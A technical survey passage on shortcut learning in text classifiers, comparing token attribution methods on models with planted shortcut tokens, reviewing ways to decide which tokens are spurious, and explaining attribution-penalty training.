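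The method needs m forward and backward passes per text. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, says this takes unacceptably long for large models and datasets. That may be too pessimistic, since Bastings and colleagues got almost the same results with 100 steps as with 1,000. The survey also objects that nobody can compute gradients for a model whose owner keeps its internals closed, and that problem is harder to get around.

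### Saturation and the choice of output

Integrated gradients is meant to solve a problem called saturation. Suppose that a model contains an internal signal for delays, which rises when "40" or "minute" is present but cannot exceed 1:

signal = min(1, a + b)

Here a is 1 if the text contains "40", and b is 1 if it contains "minute". When both words are present, the sum is 2 and the signal stays at 1. A slight change to a or b has no effect, so both gradients are zero, and so is Gradient×Input, even though the two words together raised the signal from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each word a score of 0.5, because the signal rises during the first half of the path and stays flat during the second.

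Saturation also occurs at the very end of a classifier, where it turns a total z, known as the logit, into a probability p. The slope of this last step is p(1 − p), which is tiny when the model is confident. Researchers can avoid it by computing the gradient of the logit. Alternatively, they can use the gradient of the loss, which is −ln p when p is the probability of the correct label. For a classifier with two labels and one logit, each choice multiplies the logit's gradient by a different factor:

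| Output | Factor | Railway tweet, p = 0.35 | Confident and correct, p = 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| Loss | −(1 − p) | −0.65 | −0.007 |

The factor is the same for every token in a text, so the choice cannot change the order of the tokens, except that using the loss reverses the signs. This is why logits and probabilities gave the same results for the gradient norm and for Gradient×Input in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues. With integrated gradients, the choice can change the order because the factor changes along the path.

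The choice between loss and logit matters more when someone adds up scores over many texts or penalises them during training. Scores based on the loss give a token in the misclassified railway tweet about a hundred times as much weight as a token with the same logit gradient in the confident text, while scores based on the logit weight them equally.

A classifier with several labels has one logit per label. A token that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, but it would still get a high score if the score were computed from a single logit. Scoring tokens by the difference between two logits avoids this problem, and Eshuijs and colleagues used this method in their work on GPT-2.

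### Attention, occlusion and LIME

Attention weights seem to offer a ranking for free, because the model computes them anyway. The usual score is the share of a head's attention that token i gets from the position where the model makes its prediction, averaged over the H heads of the last layer:

(1/H) Σₕ aₕᵢ

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) note in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that evidence conflicts on whether attention weights are useful as explanations. A weight measures how much a head takes from a position but not what information it takes, which may be unrelated to the label. By the last layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. Attention rollout, a variant that combines the weights of all layers, addresses only the second problem.

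Occlusion is the most direct method. It removes one token at a time and measures the change:

f(x) − f(x without token i)

Deleting tokens one at a time takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each token, so a 200-token review needs 201. It doesn't need gradients and works on any model that returns probabilities. But it misses the saturated signal, since deleting either "40" or "minute" alone leaves the signal at 1. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Part of the change in the output may then come from the damaged sentence rather than the loss of that word.

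LIME, a method from 2016, removes many random subsets of tokens and records the output for each altered text. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the tokens that remain:

f ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if token i is still in the text and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the token's score. Altered texts that are closer to the original count for more in the fit. If all the altered texts counted equally, LIME would give "40" and "minute" scores of 0.5 each, because some of the altered texts lack both words.

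LIME typically needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes, and its scores depend on which subsets of words it samples and which token replaces the removed words. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues usually got better results with [UNK], the token for unknown words, than with [MASK], the token for hidden words. They suspect this is because fine-tuning adjusts the vector for [UNK] but never uses [MASK].

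### A test with planted tokens

To find out which method to trust, researchers need a classifier whose decisive tokens they already know. Bastings and colleagues built such classifiers by planting tokens in the training data. They used short film-review sentences from the SST2 dataset, full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Their models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

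They planted three kinds of shortcut, using special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For each planted example, the researchers copied a text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the shortcut, whatever the text expressed. These examples made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

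They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, the BERT models scored at least 99.7% and the LSTMs at least 99.8%. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on the unmodified test sets dropped by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the shortcut.

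Finally, they ran each attribution method on the planted texts. For a single-token shortcut, precision is the share of texts in which the method ranked that token first. For a two-token shortcut, it is the share of the two tokens that the method ranked in the top two, averaged over texts. The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets and, in the two-token columns, over both kinds of two-token shortcut. The integrated gradients results are for the version computed from logits, and the LIME results are for the version with 3,000 altered texts.

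| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
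| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Random order | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01–0.10 |

The gradient norm, which some researchers had dismissed as too simple, was the best method for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Reducing the gradient to a single number by averaging its components, instead of taking the norm, lowered precision on BERT to between 34% and 46%. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the 12–13% precision that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported for single planted tokens in SST2.

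Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens, which suggests why Gradient×Input did poorly on BERT. When a single token was planted in IMDB reviews, Gradient×Input ranked it first in 59% of texts, yet the token's mean rank was 106, so its mean rank in the other 41% must have been about 257. A random order gave a mean rank of 120, so the reviews averaged roughly 240 tokens, and the planted token must have been at or near the bottom whenever it wasn't first. Gradient×Input evidently gave the token an extreme score in almost every text but often got the sign wrong. Ranking by absolute value might have fixed much of this, though Bastings and colleagues don't report trying it.

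BERT's design may explain the unreliable sign. The model rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before its first layer, so changing a vector's length should barely affect the output. Gradient×Input estimates that effect, so its score should be small and could easily be positive or negative. This would also explain why Gradient×Input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical figures, because moving from zero to the real vector changes only its length.

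### Choosing a method

These results favour the gradient norm for someone who suspects that a token or a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT classifier's label. The gradient norm has no sign, so they would still need to delete or replace the top tokens to see which label each one supports.

The results don't carry over to other architectures. On the LSTM, the gradient norm typically found only one of two planted tokens, while Gradient×Input was perfect for single tokens. A method that finds single tokens can still fail on pairs. In IMDB reviews, the precision of Gradient×Input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context. A developer with a different model would do better to repeat the planting on that model and then use the method that performs best. This mainly requires training one extra copy on a slightly larger dataset.

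Precision can also make a method look worse than it is. The gradient norm ranked the single planted token first in only 37% of toxic-comment texts on the LSTM, but the token's mean rank was 2, so someone reading the top five tokens would usually have found it.

In other respects the test is easier than finding spurious tokens in real data. The planted tokens always predicted the label, and they were new to the model, so they had no other meaning. With a real handle that accompanies complaints 80% of the time, the classifier's prediction also depends on words like "loved", so no method is likely to rank the handle first as reliably. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once and did not test attention weights or occlusion.

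### Evidence from newer and larger models

We know of no test from 2025 or 2026 that repeats this protocol on models with billions of parameters. The closest is Eshuijs and colleagues' work on GPT-2, which is about as old as BERT and similar in size. They inserted either the planted "Bad" actor's name or a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews, then compared how three methods scored the planted and random names. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did.

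The third method, head-based token attribution, was Eshuijs and colleagues' own. It selects the attention heads that push the prediction most strongly towards one label. For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention to it by the label information the head would copy from the token's position, then adds up the products. This separated the names about as well as LIME by one measure and more widely by another, using a single forward pass instead of 3,000. But they designed the method after studying this shortcut, and they warn that it could point to a full stop if the model had gathered its evidence there. They did not test the gradient norm, so it's unclear whether its success on BERT extends to GPT-2.

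Most tests on larger models instead measure whether the highest-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty examined attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each text, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. In 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method, the highest-scoring tokens beat the random selections less than half the time. Most of these failures involved gradient scores, which were often higher for function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", than for words like "gorgeous".

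The results depended heavily on how the researchers removed tokens. For Llama-3.2 on a sentence-pair task, the tokens with the most attention beat 86.4% of random selections when the researchers deleted the rest of the text, but only 42.6% when they replaced it with words from other texts. So even a bad result in such a test may partly reflect how the text was altered. Nobody knew which tokens these models used, so the results cannot show how often a method would rank a spurious token first.

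*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also reports poor results for gradients and attention on generative models. Both did badly at identifying the tokens that mattered in a specially built dataset with distracting tokens. The best method was the one the paper introduces, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. These results are a reason not to assume that the gradient norm works on a large generative model, but they do not establish which method to use instead.

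### What token scores leave out

A list of token scores doesn't show how the tokens interact. In the ordered-pair experiment, a perfect method ranks "#0" and "#1" highest, but the scores don't show that the order of the two tokens decides the label. The same problem occurs with natural data. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT, trained on MNLI's sentence pairs, relies on word overlap between the two sentences. Attribution might highlight the shared words, but a reader would have to guess that the repetition mattered.

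Other shortcuts are not tied to particular tokens. If a classifier treats long texts as positive, every token adds a little to the length, so none stands out. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench2, a dataset for testing models that rate chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting instead of particular words. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) makes a related point about programs that grade spoken English, which is that a gradient-based penalty can target a feature only if the model receives that feature as an explicit input.

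Style and topic pose a similar difficulty. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted shortcuts based on single words, an author's style, and how formal a text was. For the single words, SHAP scores, which average a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens, reflected the planted link and shrank as the link weakened. Style is spread over a whole text, so even accurate scores for each word might not reveal it.

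A token can have a high score without being spurious, as "loved" does in the railway tweet. The training method *DBR* (2025) nevertheless treats the tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores in each text as shortcuts, on the grounds that the prediction relies heavily on them.

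## Deciding which of those tokens are spurious

Attribution-guided masking shares the premise of *DBR*. Harkare and colleagues rank the tokens of each text by the size of their scores and flag roughly the top quarter as "potentially spurious", using no other information. This rule would flag "loved" as well as the handle in the railway table.

No calculation on the classifier and its training data can reliably distinguish spurious tokens from genuine ones. A linear classifier treats tokens as arbitrary symbols, so if you swapped "loved" and "@northrail" throughout the training tweets, their weights would swap too. A pre-trained model has learned some English, but fine-tuning trains it only to predict the labels, and it can learn to treat "movie" as a negative word. Identifying spurious tokens therefore requires information from outside the model, about what the tokens mean or how they behave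 in other data.

### Irrelevant and insufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use the word "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. The first kind is irrelevant to the label. A director's name, for example, doesn't affect the sentiment of a review, since "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whoever made the film. The second kind is needed to determine the label but isn't enough on its own. A model needs the word "not" to recognize that "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but it shouldn't predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears.

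They express the difference with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** take texts that contain the feature and have the label, and replace the feature with something else that fits. How likely is the label to change?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** take texts that have neither the feature nor the label, and add the feature. How likely is the label to appear?

The director's name has necessity and sufficiency close to zero, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, so they count both as spurious. They admit the definition may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any word. Only irrelevant features, such as the director's name, are spurious in the sense of having no bearing on what the label means.

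The two kinds of correlation also have different causes. A film's title can correlate with positive reviews because search engines return positive reviews of famous films, which is an accident of data collection. "Not" correlates with certain labels because it changes what a sentence means. The same word can correlate with a label for both reasons, as when crowd workers write contradictions by negating the sentence they are given. *Informativeness and Invariance* notes that causality researchers have generally reserved "spurious" for correlations without a direct causal explanation, which is much narrower than the definition in *Competency Problems*.

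To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in a different word and then judged the new label themselves. They estimated 0.8 for negation words in sentence pairs, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly above 0.

Irrelevant and necessary tokens require different tests. If a token is irrelevant, replacing it should not change the prediction, and any consistent change is a fault. If a token is necessary, the prediction often should change, so replacing "not" with "also" reveals nothing about overreliance. The tester has to keep the word and alter the rest of the text until the correct label changes, which introduces other difficulties. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, was right on 93.6% of the MNLI pairs that share most of their words but in which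 the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On such pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap, it was right on only 56.2%. But the HANS pairs also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the lower score can't be attributed to reliance on overlap alone.

The choice of which tokens to treat as spurious also affects the repair. Joshi and colleagues planted "!!" in MNLI as an irrelevant feature, then used a method that gradually erases a chosen feature from a model's vectors. Erasing "!!" barely changed accuracy, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop on the pairs where overlap is misleading, presumably because the model needs to know which words the sentences share to work out how they relate. Penalizing the attribution scores of a necessary word risks the same kind of damage.

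### Handles, numbers and slang

The necessity test is easy to apply to the tokens in the railway tweets. The examples below are invented.

| Text | Replacement | Does the opinion change? |
|---|---|---|
| "@northrail ngl loved the 40 minute ride" | "@southrail" for "@northrail" | No |
| same | "50" for "40" | No |
| same | "honestly" for "ngl" | No |
| "The 8:15 turned up 3 hours late" | "3 seconds" for "3 hours" | Yes |
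| "The new line saves me 3 hours a week" | "3 seconds" for "3 hours" | Yes |
| "The food on board was mid" | "hot" for "mid" | Yes |
| "Great service lol" | nothing for "lol" | Probably |

Handles turn out to be irrelevant in almost all cases. One exception is "@northrail is turning into @southrail", where the second handle is the insult. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example with a film title: "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

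Whether a number is spurious depends on its context. In the first tweet, "40" only describes the ride. In "3 hours late", the length of the delay is the complaint, and the tweet has no opinion word that a classifier could use instead. The same "3 hours" is praise when it describes time saved, so it is necessary for classifying both tweets but not sufficient on its own. A film rating such as "7/10" is closer to sufficient.

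Slang, too, is only sometimes spurious. "Ngl" fits equally well in front of "loved" and "hated", but "mid", which means mediocre, is an informal sentiment word, and "lol" can turn praise into sarcasm. Harkare and colleagues report that their method suppresses attribution on handles, hashtags and slang, and present this as a success. That seems right for handles, but if the method also suppresses attribution on "#fail" or "mid", the classifier loses some of its evidence.

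Anyone compiling a list of unwanted tokens has to classify "40" the same way for all texts, even though it is spurious in some and not in others. They are judging the average case, which depends on the texts. For example, a classifier may be able to ignore numbers in film reviews without harm but make errors if it ignores them in complaints about delays.

### Lists made by people

The most direct way to get outside information is to have a person read the words. This assumes that the person knows the vocabulary, that whether a word is spurious changes little from text to text, and that the spurious words are among those shown. Wang and Culotta addressed the last problem by showing annotators the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier, between 270 and 366 per dataset. Reading that many words takes an afternoon at most, so there seems to be little reason to skip it for a single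 classifier. Some researchers later refine such lists by studying the classifier's errors on target texts.

Wang and Culotta also tried to extend the human judgments to words that nobody had labelled. For each sentence that contains a word w, their program finds the most similar context in the data that does not contain w, comparing the words on either side. With labels of +1 and −1, it then averages the difference between the two labels over N sentences:

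effect of w = (1/N) × Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match)

"It's refreshing to see a movie that ..." is positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that ...", is negative, so this pair contributes 2. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and its match, "it works under the direction of kevin", are both positive, so this pair contributes 0. If most of a word's pairs contribute 0, the word is probably spurious.

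This works only if the data contains good matches, and often it doesn't. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, using the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and several other measures as inputs. The probability that it ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one was between 0.66 and 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It lost little accuracy when trained on words from one domain and applied to another. At 0.66, though, it would put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order, so its output is a shortlist for a human to check.

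### Comparing datasets

A second dataset for the same task can replace some of the human judgment. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) describe this approach in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. They assume that genuine words such as "good" and "terrible" matter to a classifier in every domain, while a spurious one such as "Spielberg" matters only in its own. Their procedure has three steps:

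1. **Rank the tokens.** They run a BERT classifier on a dataset and record how much attention the final layer pays to each token. They weight this by the model's confidence, average it over the dataset, and lower the scores of rare tokens.
2. **Compare the ranks.** They run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. Tokens that matter much more in the first dataset become suspects.
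3. **Swap in synonyms.** They replace each suspect with words of similar meaning. If accuracy hardly changes, they clear the token.

The third step is needed because the second also flags genuine sentiment words used mainly in one domain, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews and "ambitious" in film reviews. A classifier should treat "tasty" much as it treats "delicious", but one of the paper's kitchen-product classifiers switched from negative to positive when "loaf" replaced "bread".

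To check the results, Wang and colleagues showed each token in sample sentences to three crowd workers and asked whether it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 tokens after each step that the workers judged spurious.

| Tokens ranked by | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (restaurants and other businesses) | Amazon kitchen products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
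| Attention, compared across datasets | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Both, with the synonym test | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the top row, 49 of the 50 highest-scoring tokens from the film reviews were genuine, including "terrific" and "heartfelt", while most of those from the kitchen reviews were spurious words like "utensils" and "thermometer". A method that treats high attribution as a sign that a token is spurious would therefore help on the kitchen reviews but do harm on the film reviews, and the scores alone give no way to tell the two cases apart. These are dataset-wide attention scores, not the per-text gradient scores that attribution-guided masking uses, but Wang and colleagues got similar results with integrated gradients on the two datasets where they tried it.

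Even after all three steps, two thirds of the suspected shortcuts in the film reviews were genuine words. The crowd workers' judgments are also ambiguous, because the question did not distinguish words that are irrelevant to the sentiment from words that are insufficient to determine it. The confirmed shortcuts for Yelp include "donuts" and "patio", but also "cannot", a negation that a classifier needs.

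A cleaner test used a list that other researchers had drawn up in advance. The classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians using short biographies, and the dataset had been altered to make gender a strong clue. The procedure's top ten tokens included six of the 12 gendered words on the list, and its top 50 included nine.

The comparison cannot find a shortcut that both datasets share. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such shortcuts are common, because people often build datasets for the same task in the same way. For the railway tweets, the result would depend heavily on the second dataset. If it contained film reviews, handles would stand out, but so would "mid" and every other word that people use only on Twitter. If it contained tweets to an airline, which are also mostly complaints, a company's handle would look like a dependable sign of a negative tweet. The synonym step would also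 need adapting, since a thesaurus has no entry for @northrail.

### UNMASK: from proposed pattern to paired edits

Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, which they applied to MNLI, gets its outside knowledge from large language models. Unlike the other approaches, it tests whether the trained classifier uses a suspect pattern, and it handles patterns that no single token expresses.

GPT-4o proposed candidate patterns after reading 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels. It was prompted to find surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not essential to the task. For each of its 625 candidates, it wrote a description and a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. Qwen3-32B checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote code that did not. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172.

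The program ran every pattern on all 5,000 examples and measured its association with each label by an odds ratio. For instance, one pattern checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" and "didn't". The published figures imply that about 95 of every 300 contradictions contain such a word, compared with 84 of every 600 other pairs. The odds are 95 to 205 for contradictions and 84 to 516 for other pairs, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.8.

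Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the pattern and the label were unrelated. It serves the same purpose as the z-test for single words but remains accurate when the counts are small. Because the program tested hundreds of pattern-label combinations, it also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A pattern had to pass first on a 70% share of the examples and then on the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. The ten best patterns went on to the next stage.

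**Checking the counterexamples.** This is the first step that uses the classifier. The program collects the examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. For the railway classifier, these would be the positive tweets that contain the handle. If the classifier labels 30% of them negative, but only 10% of the positive tweets without the handle, it is probably relying on the handle. All ten MNLI patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa. The check does not prove reliance, because tweets with the handle might be harder to classify for some other reason.

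GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new text without being given the correct label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell by an average of more than three percentage points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level.

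The prompt ruled out simply swapping a suspect word for a near-synonym. In one original pair, the second sentence said that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The edited sentence still expresses a negation and contradicts the first sentence, but it uses none of the listed words. The pipeline can therefore remove particular words while keeping their meaning, including the necessary negation.

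One full run on MNLI cost less than ten dollars in fees for the language models.

### Results on sentence pairs and online comments

Of the ten MNLI patterns, BERT exploited nine and RoBERTa six, and each model exploited the same patterns in all three of its training runs. The table shows five of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean change after edits, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
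|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
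| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to what the models use. The three patterns that only BERT exploited all had higher odds ratios than the negation pattern, which both models exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about the last row, where the pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both models. That example is weak because it is still unknown whether the models exploit the pattern. The test used only 27 edited pairs and, by their own calculation, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The estimated drop of 7.4 points is also larger than the 6.8 points that counted as exploitation in the row above.

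Each drop is also only an upper limit on the contribution of one pattern, because an edit can change more than the pattern, and GPT-4o removed patterns together when they occurred together. In an audit of 50 edited MNLI pairs, a human reviewer found that five edits had shifted the label, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". A classifier should predict contradiction with less confidence after such a change.

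The pipeline's other main test, on the CivilComments collection of online comments, is closer to the problem of group names. All ten of its patterns passed on both models. Removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 48.5 points, and removing religious keywords lowered it by 43.0. The largest effect, 66.8 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Those words are a real reason to call a comment toxic, so GPT-4o was wrong to propose them as spurious. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but the pipeline relies entirely on GPT-4o to judge whether that pattern is irrelevant.

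### The result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on the film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB. It again selected ten patterns for each dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred in enough texts for the final test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

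This negative result is important because it comes from the only direct test here of naturally occurring patterns in sentiment classification. It also partly resolves the doubt about the MNLI results. If rewriting a text were enough to lower a classifier's confidence, the probabilities should have fallen here too, at least on SST-2, where the texts average only 19 tokens.

But the patterns were largely sentiment words, such as "stupid", "terrible", "superb" and "excellent" for IMDB, and "awful", "enjoyable" and "great" for SST-2. GPT-4o had proposed them despite the instruction to leave out anything essential to the task. The edits then had to keep the review's sentiment, so a negative review without "terrible" was still negative in other words, and BERT still recognised it as negative, as a good classifier should. BERT can do this without having learned to ignore such words, though Ravuru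 and Srivastava suggest in one place that it has. When they erased the directions that encode these patterns from BERT's vectors, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%.

The experiment shows that BERT does not depend on a handful of particular opinion words, but it provides little evidence about spurious tokens. None of the 20 patterns involves a handle or a number, even though film ratings can determine an IMDb classifier's prediction, and the only slang is sentiment words such as "crap". The experiment also covers only one model and one training run, and it looked for patterns only in film reviews, so it could not have detected a fault that appears when the classifier is applied to tweets.

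Someone worried that a classifier relies on handles could run the same stages on labelled tweets, and most of the stages would be simpler. One line of code can detect a handle, and the edit needs no language model because swapping one company's handle for another leaves the opinion unchanged in nearly every tweet. With numbers, a person would still have to read the edited tweets, since changing "3 hours late" to "3 seconds late" changes the correct label.

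## Training against a list of unwanted tokens

The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying on unwanted tokens is to delete them from every text, both in training and in use. A less drastic method keeps the tokens and adds an attribution penalty to the training loss, a term that grows with the tokens' attribution scores.

### The general objective

For one text, the penalised loss is

loss = −ln p(correct label) + λ × Σ φᵢ²

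Here φᵢ is the attribution score of token i, the sum runs over the listed tokens in the text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the scores makes the penalty depend on their size and not on which label they favour. If the list contains the handle and the number from the railway tweet, whose scores were −1.2 and −0.9, the squares add up to 2.25. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.45 and the loss rises from 1.05 to 1.50. Training can then lower the loss by moving those two scores toward zero as well as by making the correct label more probable.

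The idea comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. (Andrew Ross is not the Ross of the film-rating study.) They mark the irrelevant parts of each training example and penalise the squared gradient on those parts. They chose a penalty over deletion because human marks can be imprecise. A word list is the special case where the same words are marked in every text.

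The penalty uses the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all the labels. With two labels, this equals the logit's gradient times (1 − 2p). The factor is 0.3 for the misclassified railway tweet and −0.99 for a text with p = 0.993, so the penalty falls mainly on confident predictions. A penalty on the gradient of the loss would instead shrink as the classifier became confident and correct.

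Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their network scored 96% on the ordinary images. They then added a small grey square to a corner of each image, with a shade that indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy fell to 55%. Penalising the gradients inside the squares restored the original accuracy. This was an easy case, since they knew exactly where the squares were and the squares were irrelevant to the task. On their one text dataset, they used gradients to explain predictions and to search for alternative classifiers, but did not try a list of unwanted words.

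Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces the idea of penalising gradients to double backpropagation, a 1992 technique that penalises the gradients of all the inputs to make a network less sensitive to small changes in them. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) generalises the approach to any differentiable attribution method, meaning one for which a developer can compute during training how the scores change with the model's parameters. The method it uses can also score interactions between features, so a developer could penalise a combination of words.

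### What second derivatives cost

Training adjusts each parameter θ according to the derivative of the loss with respect to θ. If the attribution score is itself a gradient, g = ∂f/∂x, the derivative of its square is

∂(g²)/∂θ = 2g × ∂²f/∂x∂θ

The last factor is a second derivative, which measures how a change in the parameter would alter the model's sensitivity to the token. Software can compute the product without building the full matrix of second derivatives. It runs a backward pass to get g, treats that pass as part of the calculation, and runs a second backward pass through the whole calculation.

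The extra training time depends mostly on how many gradients each attribution score needs. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised integrated gradients in a small network. Training took 30 minutes with 50 steps per score and 6 minutes with 10 steps, compared with 1 minute for plain training. When Bose and colleagues penalised integrated gradients in BERT, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 7 to 15 times as long as in plain fine-tuning. Penalising attention weights multiplied by their gradients also involves second derivatives but needs no repeated steps, and an epoch took at most 1.8 times as long as in plain fine-tuning.

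### The linear case

In a linear classifier, the penalty turns into something much more familiar. Code each feature as +1 or −1, as in the two-cue model, so that z = w_g × g + w_s × s, where g is the genuine cue and s the spurious one. The attribution score of the spurious cue is w_s × s, whether one uses Gradient×Input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, or occlusion that sets the feature to zero. Its square is

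(w_s × s)² = w_s² × s² = w_s²

since s² is always 1. Every text therefore contributes the same penalty, and the average loss is

average cross-entropy + λ × w_s²

The added term is a ridge penalty, which statisticians normally apply to all the weights to keep them small. Here it applies only to the weight of the listed feature. If the feature is instead coded 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent, the penalty is λ × w_s² times the share of texts containing the token.

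The table gives the weights that minimise this loss in the two-cue model, whose spurious cue becomes random in the target domain.

| λ | Weight of genuine cue | Weight of spurious cue | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
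| 1 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Full suppression | 1.39 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full suppression lowers source accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises target accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80. Both accuracies change all at once at λ ≈ 0.044, where the spurious weight drops below the genuine one. A weaker penalty reduces the target loss but changes no predicted labels, so a developer who tried only λ = 0.01 might wrongly conclude that the penalty does not work.

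The weight of the genuine cue ends where it began, at 1.39. The penalty has only stopped the spurious cue from outweighing the opinions expressed in the text.

### Why a transformer can escape the penalty

Even a linear classifier can avoid a ridge penalty on one weight by relying on another feature that carries the same information. If the list for the railway tweets contains only "40", training can move the weight from "40" to "minute", which nearly always accompanies it, and the classifier can make almost the same predictions without the penalty.

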